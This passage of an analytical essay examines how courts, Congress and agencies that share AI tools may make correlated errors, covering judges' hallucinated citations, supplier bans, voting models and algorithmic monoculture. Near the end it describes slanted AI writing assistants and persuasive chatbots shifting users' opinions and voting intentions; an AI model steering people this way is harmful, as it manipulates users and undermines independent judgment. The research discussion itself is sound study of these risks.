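| A Senate chairman's letter | The clerk's use of AI | Three months |
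| The Fifth Circuit | The faulty legal reasoning, and the nonexistent case again | 13 to 15 months |

The state was the fastest check on the order. Its lawyers knew who was in the case and had just lost, so they had the knowledge and the incentive to read the order closely. The plaintiffs' lawyers must also have known that the order listed parties who were not their clients, but the ruling was in their favour, and it was the state that raised the errors. In Shavell's account, appeals work through this combination of knowledge and incentive.

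The reporters and the senator also asked good questions quickly, but they could not change the ruling. The Fifth Circuit had that power but took 15 months. It also needed the original order, which Wingate had removed from public view. He reasonably wanted to keep anyone from citing a flawed order in a later case, but the state's proposal to keep it on the docket, marked as superseded, would have dealt with that risk without hiding anything. The panel could read the original only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion, and Smith called the court "lucky" to have it.

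### Other judges and their AI errors

On the day Wingate withdrew his order, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion that misstated the outcomes of cases and contained made-up quotations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) covers the letters both judges later sent. Neals said a law school intern had used ChatGPT without permission and without telling anyone. Like Wingate, he said the document had not gone through his office's usual review.

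An Oklahoma state judge told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research himself and had drafted an order citing two cases that do not exist. Judges, as well as clerks and interns, can introduce such errors. All three judges could have caught the nonexistent cases or quotations by looking them up.

Courts had already punished people outside the judiciary for similar mistakes. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court decisions about AI, describes a man without a lawyer who sued Amazon in Mississippi's other federal district. He cited a nonexistent case, and when Amazon pointed this out, he filed a motion citing six more. The judge sanctioned him in April 2025. In February 2026, a Fifth Circuit panel that included Smith considered whether to sanction a lawyer for a brief with unsupported quotations and citations. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote the opinion. On appeal, the panel took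 Wingate off the case but imposed no other penalty.

The law protects judges more than it protects lawyers, because a judge who faced punishment for every bad ruling might start to rule for whoever controls the punishment. That is a poor reason to excuse a judge for citing a decision that does not exist, since a rule against such citations would apply no matter which side won.

### How many judges use AI

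Researchers at Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. LawNext reports these results, among others:

| Use of AI in judicial work | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Any of the listed tools, at least rarely | 61.6% |
| Any of the listed tools, weekly or daily | about 22% |
| Westlaw's AI research tools | 38.4% |
| ChatGPT | 28.6% |
| For legal research | 30% |
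| To inform decisions | 4.5% |
| To draft documents that they file | 1.8% |
| To make decisions | 1.8% |

The 1.8% figure for drafting represents about two people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 6%. Judges with something embarrassing to report may not have answered.

The drafting question also covered only judges' own use of AI. A clerk did the AI drafting for Wingate's order, so a judge in his position might honestly have answered that he never used AI to draft. Several judges were unsure what their staff did with AI. One said that a clerk, out of curiosity, had asked an AI to write a memo on a question she had just researched, and 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake.

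Westlaw, one of the main databases of American court decisions, is also the leading supplier of AI to judges. If its AI users were spread randomly, at least two of the four judges who hear a case at trial and on appeal would have used it at some time in about half of all cases, and all four would have in 2%. But Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* shows that the researchers invited 51 appeal judges and six replied, so the survey provides almost no evidence about appeal judges.

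Using the same supplier also does not necessarily mean making the same errors. Most of these judges used the tools monthly or less, and mainly to find cases they could read for themselves. Judges and lawyers shared databases long before AI. AI adds a ranking of the cases and a summary of what they mean, and a judge in a hurry might not read further. The survey did not measure how often the tools are wrong, whether different tools make the same mistakes, or which tools lawyers use.

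### One judge's experiment

How well AI would do a judge's work is hard to measure, because appeals tend to concern questions on which competent lawyers disagree. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored above the average human candidate on the American bar exam, but that exam is graded against an answer key.

Corbo also describes an experiment by Kevin Newsom, an appeals judge in another circuit. A 2024 case depended on whether some work counted as "landscaping", and Newsom asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. He thought that a model trained on enormous amounts of everyday writing might reflect ordinary usage better than a dictionary. He also thought that judges rarely explain why they prefer one dictionary's definition to another's. He recommended that judges who try this publish their questions and the answers.

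Newsom also tested the method on "toboggan", which means a sledge and, in some regions, a knitted cap. ChatGPT mentioned only the sledge. In a dispute over a shipment of caps, a judge who relied on that answer would wrong people who use the word differently from most writers on the internet. A second judge who checked the ruling by asking ChatGPT the same question would probably get the same answer.

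### How one tool could mislead every court

Suppose a popular research tool misstates what a real decision held. A lawyer relies on the tool's summary in a brief, and the opposing lawyer checks it with the same tool and finds nothing to dispute. The judge's clerk uses the tool to draft the ruling, and on appeal another clerk uses it to check the ruling's reasoning. Even if the appeals court decides the law afresh, it is unlikely to catch the error if its research starts from the same summary. This would be a common-mode failure, like the shared belief that carried Carrie Buck's case through four stages of review.

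Invented cases are unlikely to get that far, because an ordinary database search exposes them. *Cousins* lasted as long as it did because the people who could have removed it apparently did not look it up. A misread case is harder to notice. The hardest error to find may be the tool's omission of a relevant decision, since checking the cases it did cite would not reveal the gap.

Corbo applies Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's 2021 argument about monoculture to courts. Even if one tool is more accurate than any alternative, decisions can become worse overall once everyone uses it, because different readings of the law disappear. In courts, a mistaken ruling can also become a precedent. Later judges may follow it, and research tools may then present it as support for the same mistake.

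Corbo gives no example of this, and none of the known cases is one. Mississippi's lawyers found the false parties and quotations by comparing the order with the complaint and the law, and the reporters found the nonexistent case by searching for it. Neither group relied on the clerk's chatbot, and the errors were idiosyncratic enough for an outsider to notice.

This is only mildly reassuring, because the known cases are the ones somebody noticed. If every lawyer and judge in a case relied on the same wrong summary, the ruling would look ordinary and nobody would have reason to question it. To find such rulings, researchers would have to sample decisions and read the cited cases without the tools the courts had used.

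The losing side is probably still the best protection against such errors, because a lawyer with a lot at stake has a strong reason to read the original decisions rather than a summary. But many people go to court without a lawyer, and some of them depend on a chatbot for their research.

### Rules for judges

When Wingate wrote his letter in October 2025, his district had no rule on litigants' use of AI. In the Northwestern survey, about a third of federal judges allowed their staff to use it, 20.4% banned it, 17.6% discouraged it and 24.1% had no official policy. Some judges who banned AI still allowed the tools built into Westlaw.

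Higher courts have commented on judges' use of AI without laying down detailed rules. In a February 2026 opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), the Fifth Circuit discussed a trial judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* that he used AI alongside his own work on an election case. The court quoted Grassley's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", which leaves considerable room for using it in research and summaries.

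New York has gone further, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of the measures compared here.

| Rule | What it requires | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wingate's office, 2025 | Review by a second clerk, and a printed copy of each cited case | Anything, if staff skip the procedure again |
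| New York's court system | Court staff may use only approved tools, after training | Errors that the approved tools share |
| New York bill, proposed November 2026 | Citing laws or cases that do not exist would be misconduct | Invented facts, and real cases misread |
| European Union's AI Act | Tools that help judges research and apply the law count as high-risk, and a human must make the final decision | A judge who signs a draft without reading it closely |

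New York's list of approved tools is a sensible way to keep bad ones out. It also steers the state's courts towards the same few products, so any remaining errors are more likely to appear in several courts at once.

None of these measures requires the writer and the checker of a draft to use different tools. Corbo suggests asking several models the same question and comparing the answers, to guard against people manipulating one of them. That helps less if the models make the same mistakes, as many did when Kim and colleagues tested them on multiple-choice questions. Wingate's rule about printed cases may do more, because a clerk who reads the decision itself does not depend on a summary.

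## Legislators and officials who share AI suppliers

Unlike a court order, a new law has no case file that lawyers can check it against. In October 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, passed an ordinance that spares residents the cost of replacing a stolen water meter. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed the ordinance, later revealed that ChatGPT had written it.

### The Porto Alegre ordinance

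The idea was Rosário's own, and he sent ChatGPT a 289-character request, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). He then gave the result to his 35 colleagues without changing a word or mentioning where it came from, the Associated Press reports. Several committees approved the bill before the full council passed it unanimously, according to NDTV's *This City Passed World's First AI-Drafted Law Written By ChatGPT* (2023). The mayor signed it, and it took effect on 23 November. Rosário revealed its origin six days later.

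The council's approval of Rosário's bill is weak evidence of a failure of review, because the council was judging the bill and not its author, and nobody seems to have found a mistake in it. Careful and careless readers would both have approved a sound bill, so we can learn almost nothing from the vote about how closely anyone read it. Rosário had also picked a dull subject because he expected it to pass easily, according to To Vima's *The city that's trying to replace politicians with computers*. A real test would plant errors in a number of bills and count how many the committees found.

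Rosário told the Associated Press that his bill would never have reached a vote if he had disclosed that ChatGPT wrote it. If he is right, some colleagues would have rejected it because of its author, much as conference reviewers favoured papers because of who wrote them. *This Brazilian city passes its first-ever law drafted by AI chatbot ChatGPT* (Singh, 2023) reports that the council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, at first called the episode a "dangerous precedent". He had some reason to worry even if this bill was fine, because ChatGPT wrote it in about 15 seconds, and committees that receive many more bills will have less time to read each one.

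### What Congress uses

The US House of Representatives banned its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 and began bringing it back a year later. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) quotes Speaker Mike Johnson arguing that AI would save money and add to Congress's capacity. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences, and about half were in use by August 2026, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). House staff may also use ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. In June the House released a secure chatbot to all its staff, according to the House Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026), which does not name the chatbot. The House now offers a class called "AI and Legislative Writing".

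The Senate allows Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini. The decision, reprinted in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*, gives every employee Copilot and one free licence for either ChatGPT or Gemini. Senate offices still may not use more advanced tools, according to McDaniel's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026).

House offices that bought their own AI tools mostly bought ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *What is Congress's favorite AI tool* summarises a CNBC analysis of House spending records for the year to March 2026. ChatGPT accounted for $100,580 of the $113,740 that CNBC could trace to AI suppliers, or 88%. According to Quartz (2026), 44 Democratic and 27 Republican offices bought it, about one in six members' offices. These figures leave out free accounts, Copilot and nearly all of the Senate. Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models,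 so an aide who checks a Copilot answer with ChatGPT may be consulting two versions of the same system.

House rules forbid staff from giving a chatbot constituents' personal details or letting it finalise legislation. The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* reports that a manager must approve using AI for letters to constituents or a member's talking points, while staff may generally use it for internal work that involves no sensitive information or major decisions. The Washington Post found nobody who knew of a staff member being punished for breaking these rules, and most staff it interviewed did not know the rules.

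### Who notices the mistakes

In the summer of 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed an amendment to the annual defence bill. The first line of the amendment's summary was garbled and included a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". An aide had pasted in a chatbot's answer without tidying it, and a screenshot soon spread on social media. The aide had broken no House rule, and Luna shrugged it off.

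Readers noticed the summary because of a clumsy paste. A fluent but inaccurate summary of the amendment would have attracted much less attention, and congressional staff told the Post that chatbots sometimes invent bills.

Outsiders have also caught false citations in government reports. In May 2025, reporters at the news site NOTUS found that a White House report on children's health cited studies that do not exist. The White House blamed formatting. Later that year, Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed invented references in a report the consultancy Deloitte had written for the Australian government. Deloitte admitted using an OpenAI model and refunded part of its fee.

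In all three cases, the office that published the errors missed them, and outsiders found them by reading the published text. Outsiders cannot check internal memos, briefing notes and draft questions this way, and those are the documents for which the House gives its staff the most freedom to use AI. The US Transportation Department has planned to draft regulations with Gemini, but outsiders could check those, because US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and take comments on it.

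### Losing a supplier

Offices that share a supplier may all receive the same mistaken or slanted answer, or may all lose the tool at the same time. On two occasions in 2026, many offices lost a tool at once.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The Defense Department had wanted Anthropic to drop limits on military use of Claude. The company refused, saying it wanted to prevent mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reports that agencies had up to six months to comply, but several did so immediately. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* describes what some agencies lost, and The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* covers what the State Department used instead.

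| Agency | Use of Claude | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | Available to all staff since December 2025 | Switched off |
| Treasury | Coding, by about 100 engineers | Moved to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, easily by its own account |
| State Department | In StateChat, an internal chatbot with thousands of users | Moved to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model |
| NASA | One pilot chatbot and one planned | No clear substitute |

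The State Department had designed StateChat to work with several models, so its staff kept their chatbot but got a weaker model. NASA's chatbots apparently had no backup model. The health department was the most exposed, since it had given its whole workforce a product from one supplier, Anthropic, less than three months earlier, under a deal that charged each agency $1 for a year.

The Pentagon turned to OpenAI, which said its agreement also rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons (NDTV Profit, *US State Department Turns To OpenAI Chatbot*, 2026). The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge called the government's actions "illegal and baseless" (Alder, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). A week later a Pentagon official said the label still applied (Alder, *Anthropic faces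 different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026).

The second interruption affected private customers too. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so Anthropic disabled both models for everyone (Fortune, 2026). The government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic began restoring general access on 1 July.

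Customers could still use Anthropic's older models during the suspension, so it probably reduced the quality of most customers' work more than it interrupted it. But the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). An office that kept one company's newest model as a backup for the other's could have found both unavailable.

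Suppose each AI supplier is unavailable 5% of the time. If four agencies share one supplier, all four are without a tool 5% of the time. If each has a different supplier and the interruptions are unrelated, all four are without one less than 0.001% of the time. Each agency still loses its tool 5% of the time, so separate suppliers mainly prevent all the agencies from losing their tools at once. They offer less protection when one official can order several suppliers to stop.

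Both interruptions came from the executive branch, which Congress is supposed to check. The February order did not apply to Congress, and the House still allowed Claude in August. The June order affected Congress too, because the models became unavailable to everyone. Losing chatbots would only slow down a legislature that can do its research without them, but one that relied on them would depend on the president in a way Madison would have objected to.

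### Receiving the same answer

A shared supplier's influence on what offices write is harder to notice than a missing tool, though some of it is visible. The House's version of Copilot, for example, will not write text that criticises a party or politician. The restriction treats both parties alike, but criticism is a large part of overseeing a government, and one setting affects every office that uses the tool. Staff can at least see the refusal and write the criticism themselves.

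Legislators and officials cannot see what a chatbot leaves out. One Republican aide told the Post that his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the members' questions. If the officials due to testify use a similar model to predict those questions, they will arrive with answers to the obvious ones. If the models overlook an awkward question, perhaps nobody will raise it, and the hearing would still seem thorough to everyone present.

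A second supplier is not enough to protect against this, because Kim and colleagues found that rival companies' models often make the same mistakes. A backup that makes exactly the same mistakes as the first model is still useful during an interruption, but not for checking the first model's answers.

### The case for common tools

Shared tools are easier to secure. According to the Senate memo, whatever staff type into Copilot stays inside a protected government system. But one House aide told the Post he had loaded years of text messages with reporters into his personal Claude account. Without an approved tool, more staff would probably use personal accounts this way.

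Shared suppliers also make it possible to teach everyone the same rules. Wilson (2026), who trains congressional staff, told the House in March that people in every session said they felt behind and unsure what they were allowed to do. Buying centrally also costs less, though a first-year price of $1 may be meant to win customers who will later find it hard to leave.

A fault in a shared tool also needs fixing only once, and more people can find it. If each user has a 1% chance of recognising a particular mistake, ten users have a 10% chance that at least one will, and 300 users have a 95% chance. This works only if users notice mistakes independently and report them to someone who can act. Having more users helps little with a slant that most of them share or an omission that none of them can see.

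House offices chose their own AI products, but most of their traceable spending went to one, so the House already has much of the concentration without these benefits. A common secure system that runs several models, like StateChat, would be better, with staff able to see which model wrote an answer. It would protect the data and keep other models available when a supplier disappears. The models would not err differently as a result, but staff could at least compare them.

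### What would show that the branches err together

Nobody seems to have tested whether separate branches of government now make the same mistakes because they use the same AI. A POPVOX analysis of House records found that identifiable spending on AI tools in early 2026 was 3.5 times that of a year before. Spending records show which offices bought a subscription but not which documents they wrote with it.

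A test would need documents from two branches on the same subjects, a record of which tool helped to write each one, and experts who check them without using those tools. Suppose a House committee and an agency each summarise the same 1,000 bills, and each gets 40 seriously wrong. If their errors were unrelated, about 1.6 bills on average would be wrong in both sets. If 20 were, the errors would be related, though perhaps only because those bills were hard to understand. The experts would then have to check whether the mistakes were the same, because two people might misread the same difficult clause but are unlikely to invent the same nonexistent law.

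The records are the main obstacle. In October 2026, the senior Democrats on two House committees asked for a briefing on President Trump's use of AI to inform military operations, including how the government keeps the records (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). The law may require the White House to keep his chatbot conversations, according to *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* (Dille, 2026).

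The February order also created a natural experiment. The State Department had to change its model within days, while House offices could keep using Claude. If sharing a model causes shared errors, the department's mistakes should have become less like those of offices that used Claude and more like those of offices that used ChatGPT after the switch. An inspector general with access to internal documents could check this. Some of the records probably still exist, because the health department told its staff that it would preserve their Claude histories when it switched the system off.

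## When every member consults the same AI system

The harm a shared AI system does depends partly on how an institution combines its members' judgments. The simplest case is a committee that votes on one question. Suppose each of its fifteen members is right 70% of the time, and an AI assistant, whose errors are independent of theirs, is right 90% of the time. Some members vote on their own judgment, and the rest copy the assistant.

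| Members who copy the assistant | Majority right overall | Majority right when the assistant is right | Majority right when the assistant is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Two | 96.7% | 98.2% | 83.5% |
| Five | 93.7% | 99.8% | 38.3% |
| Seven | 90.6% | over 99.9% | 5.8% |
| Eight or more | 90.0% | 100% | 0% |

If two members of a fifteen-member committee copy the assistant, the committee does better, because two votes that are 90% reliable replace two that are 70% reliable, and the other thirteen members can still outvote them. If five copy it, the committee does worse than it would without the assistant. Once eight copy it, the other seven can't change the outcome.

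A member who copies the AI raises her own accuracy from 70% to 90%. If members care about their personal records or want to save time, all fifteen will copy, and the committee's error rate will rise from 5% to 10%. A member who cared only about the committee's decision would refuse to copy if two colleagues already did. But she would have to know what her colleagues were doing, and people often consult chatbots in private.

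Copying the assistant helps the committee if the assistant is more accurate than the unaided majority. An assistant that is right 97% of the time improves the committee even if everyone copies it, though the committee would do better, at 98.3%, if only four members copied it. Small committees gain more easily, since a majority of three unaided members is right only 78% of the time, and so do committees whose members already tend to make the same mistakes. In the earlier example where a panic or a false witness sometimes misled everyone, a majority of fifteen was right only 75% of the time. Copying an assistant that is right 90% of the time would be a large improvement there, if the panic or false witness did not mislead the assistant too.

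### Two firms and one ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved a similar result for hiring. Two firms each have one vacancy and hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can rank candidates with its own recruiters or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. However accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would do better to use, regardless of the other's choice. Yet if both firms use it, their two hires are worse on average than if both had used their own recruiters.

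In one of their models, a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In an example using this model, three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to any firm. Recruiters rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

| | Other firm uses its recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
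|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiters | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and get 6.18 each instead of 6.21. Most of the loss comes from cases in which the first firm hires the middle candidate by mistake, leaving the best one available. In those cases, the shared ranking has already placed the best candidate too low, and it ranks that candidate above the worst one only 68% of the time, whereas the second firm's own recruiters would do so 76% of the time.

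The theorem requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the candidate a ranking places first must on average be better than the one it places second. This gives the firm hiring second a reason to want its own ranking. Second, that firm must do better when its rival is less accurate, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate available.

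The proof starts at the level of accuracy where a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or its own recruiters. A firm that uses recruiters does better if its rival also uses recruiters, so both firms would gain if both gave up the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers to use it, but both would still gain if both gave it up.

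The loss can be small, about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. The conditions also fail in some standard models. In one, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In another, with fifteen candidates, a firm does better using the same ranking as its rival than using an equally accurate one of its own.

Hiring differs from voting because nobody combines the firms' judgments. Independence helps firms because one can hire someone the other overlooked. A committee makes one decision, so nobody else can choose an option it overlooked. A firm that shares a ranking with another firm may also have to hire the ranking's second choice, which gives it some reason to look for information of its own. A committee member who cares only about her own accuracy has no such reason.

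### Whether AI errors reached human forecasters

These models assume that people adopt the AI's answers. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for evidence of this on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. He asked three AI models for forecasts on 568 settled yes-or-no questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three together provided little more information than one independent forecaster. Part of that correlation comes from unforeseeable events, which make all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction.

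To test whether the errors had spread to people, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. For each one he compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' answers. But forecasts tend to move towards the truth as events unfold, and the models' answers were often close to it. After he allowed for the actual outcomes, a ten-point gap between the models and the crowd predicted a move of only 0.2 points towards the models. The plausible range ran from 0.3 points away from them to 0.7 points towards them.

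The study therefore found no transmission, but it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually good, with errors about half as large as the best model's on a standard score, so they had little reason to defer to a model. The site reports a median, which hardly moves if a few people copy a chatbot. The timing also weakens the result, because by February 2023 people had had ChatGPT for only about two months, and Spiro compared their forecasts with those of models that companies released later.

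Spiro's other finding is more relevant to values. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's errors varied by subject in much the same way as the models' errors did later. For example, both overestimated the chance of a "yes" on technology questions by about 25 percentage points. Because the comparison covers only five subjects, it is weak evidence that the models learned human biases from human writing. Someone who shares a bias with an AI system may then take its agreement as confirmation.

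### Consulting several AI advisers

People can try to protect themselves by asking more than one AI. In an online experiment reported in *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Participants predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. They recorded their own answer, read the advice and then gave a final answer. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, and a language model wrote out their reasons.

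Three advisers beat one by three or four percentage points on the income and dating tasks, but made no reliable difference on reoffending. Five were not reliably better than one on any task. Agreement among the advisers mattered a great deal. For the three-adviser groups, the next table shows how often participants who started with the right answer kept it when most of the advisers were wrong.

| Task | All three advisers agreed | Advisers split two to one |
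|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, people were much more willing to trust themselves when one adviser dissented. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people likewise went along with a wrong majority much less often if one other person disagreed with it. Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign agreement at random, so the unanimous cases may have differed in other ways too. When five advisers split three to two, participants' final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

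*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how much disagreement a user should expect. With twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, but at least two advisers will dissent from it 61% of the time. A visible split can therefore be normal. If advisers are less than 80% accurate, a large enough panel will split more often than its majority is right. At 70% accuracy, this happens with fourteen advisers.

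The user is also right to be less confident after a close vote. If fourteen independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time on average, but only 84% of the time when the vote is eight to six.

Unanimity is harder to interpret because a user sees the same three matching answers whether the advisers are independent or copies. Three independent advisers with 70% accuracy will all agree 37% of the time, and they will be right in 93% of those cases. Three copies of one adviser will always agree and will be right 70% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which people often treated related signals as independent, so users would probably overrate agreement among copies.

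Someone who keeps records could notice that the advisers agree too often, since independent advisers with this accuracy should split 63% of the time. But advisers also agree often if most questions are easy and a few are hard for all of them, and Jo and colleagues faced this difficulty.

### The case for a shared system

Hedden and Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that monoculture is less harmful than many people think. Their paper deals mainly with hiring. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theorem, so he is partly answering his own earlier work.

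Critics worry that a candidate rejected by one firm will be rejected by every firm that uses the same algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan reply that this doesn't leave more people without jobs. If three people apply for two jobs, one of them will be unemployed whether or not the firms share a ranking. A shared ranking also doesn't necessarily exclude a particular group more often. If nobody knows anything about the algorithms' biases, the group's risk of exclusion is the same either way.

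Fairness may still require that everyone have some chance. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* argues that people with a claim to a good have a serious complaint if winning it was "never on the cards". Hedden and Raghavan reply that job candidates have unequal claims, because some are better qualified, and that a shared system could also include some randomness.

They also consider whether a single algorithm would make hiring easier to game, since everyone would know what to aim at. They think this depends on the design, because a score that averages many measures is harder to game. Separate systems, meanwhile, may favor wealthier candidates, who can send more applications.

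Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of independent information more seriously, but offer three replies. First, human recruiters share biases too, so replacing them sacrifices less independence than the models assume. Second, firms can look for their own information when it pays, and under certain assumptions this means the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one firms reach by themselves. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also proves a limit on the loss in a hiring market and concludes that there is no grave risk to overall welfare there. Third, a shared system can combine many separate judgments. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, a ranking based on the average of all the firms' estimates produced better hires than separate rankings did.

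The objection they find most compelling is about learning. If everyone relies on the same records and picks whatever looks best, a good option that starts badly may never get another try. Separate groups make different early choices. They simulated this and found that society identified the better of two options more often when the groups did not share information. They reply that large platforms already experiment, and that firms have to try lower-ranked candidates when others have taken the best ones.

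Hedden and Raghavan's argument is fairly convincing for hiring, but several replies depend on there being a fixed number of jobs, each held by one person. Courts don't have a fixed number of convictions, and an office that decides disability claims could wrongly refuse everyone in a group. If four stages of review use the same tool, all four can refuse the same person without anyone else being approved instead. Courts and agencies also have few competitors that would profit from finding the people they overlooked. Hedden and Raghavan leave criminal justice and medicine to future work.

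The reply about combining judgments works only if there are separate judgments to combine, and Hedden and Raghavan admit that collecting them may be impractical. If officials have all consulted the same assistant before giving their opinions, averaging those opinions mostly reproduces the assistant's answer.

### When the assistant has a slant

Suppose the fifteen members must now judge whether measures are unjust, and one measure in ten targets a particular minority. The assistant always approves the measures against this minority and judges every other measure correctly. It is still right 90% of the time, but all its errors fall on one group. If every member copies it, the committee never protects the minority, whereas fifteen unaided members would recognise 95% of the injustices against it.

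An assistant can also influence people who do not copy it. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These people's posts leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Chatbots instructed to persuade have also changed some people's voting intentions. Advice on moral questions may sometimes have the opposite effect, since Tsuchiya and Baba mention earlier evidence that large panels of AI advisers can provoke resistance or polarise people.

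A small influence on each member can greatly change a measure's chance of passing. If each of fifteen members supports a measure with 50% probability, it passes half the time. If an assistant raises that probability to 60% for every member, the measure passes 79% of the time. A typical vote would be nine to six, which looks like ordinary disagreement. The members still differ from each other about as much as before, so comparing their votes with each other would not reveal that all of them had moved in the same direction. Detecting the shift would require comparing their votes with those of people who had not used the assistant, or with the members' own earlier votes.

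A shared assistant could also improve a committee's values. When a whole society shares a prejudice, a majority vote makes decisions worse, and an assistant free of that prejudice would help a great deal. But if models learn their biases from human writing, as Spiro suggests, the assistant will probably share the most widespread prejudices. Without known correct answers to check against, the committee could not easily tell whether its assistant was prejudiced.

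### Remedies

In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, participants wrote down an answer before they consulted the AI and still gave up many correct ones. An institution gets more protection if it counts members' first answers. If everyone in the committee of fifteen voted unaided and the assistant had two votes of its own, the committee would be right 97.3% of the time, more often than with any number of copiers. When the assistant was wrong, the committee would still be right 87% of the time.

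*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) proposes a cheaper version. A person and a machine decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. If all three are right 80% of the time, the result is right about 90% of the time. But if the machine is right 90% of the time and the people 70%, the result is right only 87% of the time, worse than the machine alone. The votes need different weights when one party is much more accurate.

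Using different suppliers would work well if their systems erred independently. If three groups of five members each copied a different assistant that was right 90% of the time, the committee would be right 97.2% of the time. Real systems are more alike. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market in which fifty AI agents chose among twenty haulage companies. Agents built on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models all had the same favourite on the first day, and mixing suppliers had no clearly detectable effect on how concentrated the market became. That favourite may have been the best choice, so this is evidence of similar preferences rather than shared mistakes.

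*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains when training several models can help. If a model errs because of random choices during training, another model trained on the same data may get the case right. If the data contain no examples of a group, every model may fail on that group, and only more data will help. For example, if one person in a thousand belongs to the group, a random sample of 1,000 people will miss it completely 37% of the time, and a sample of 5,000 less than 1% of the time.

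An institution could also bar some members from using AI. It would have to bar at least eight of the fifteen to stop the others from deciding every vote by copying the AI. With thirteen barred, the committee would be right 96.7% of the time. The rule is hard to enforce because every barred member could improve her own record by cheating, and conference organisers caught hundreds of reviewers using AI after they had promised not to. Barred members would also need briefings that AI had not written, or it would still influence them.

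Barring some members from using the assistant can also help detect a slant. If an institution chose the barred members at random and changed them regularly, it could compare their votes with their colleagues' votes on the same cases. If the members who used the assistant kept approving more measures against one group, the institution would have a reason to examine the assistant, even though the institution's votes had looked normal.
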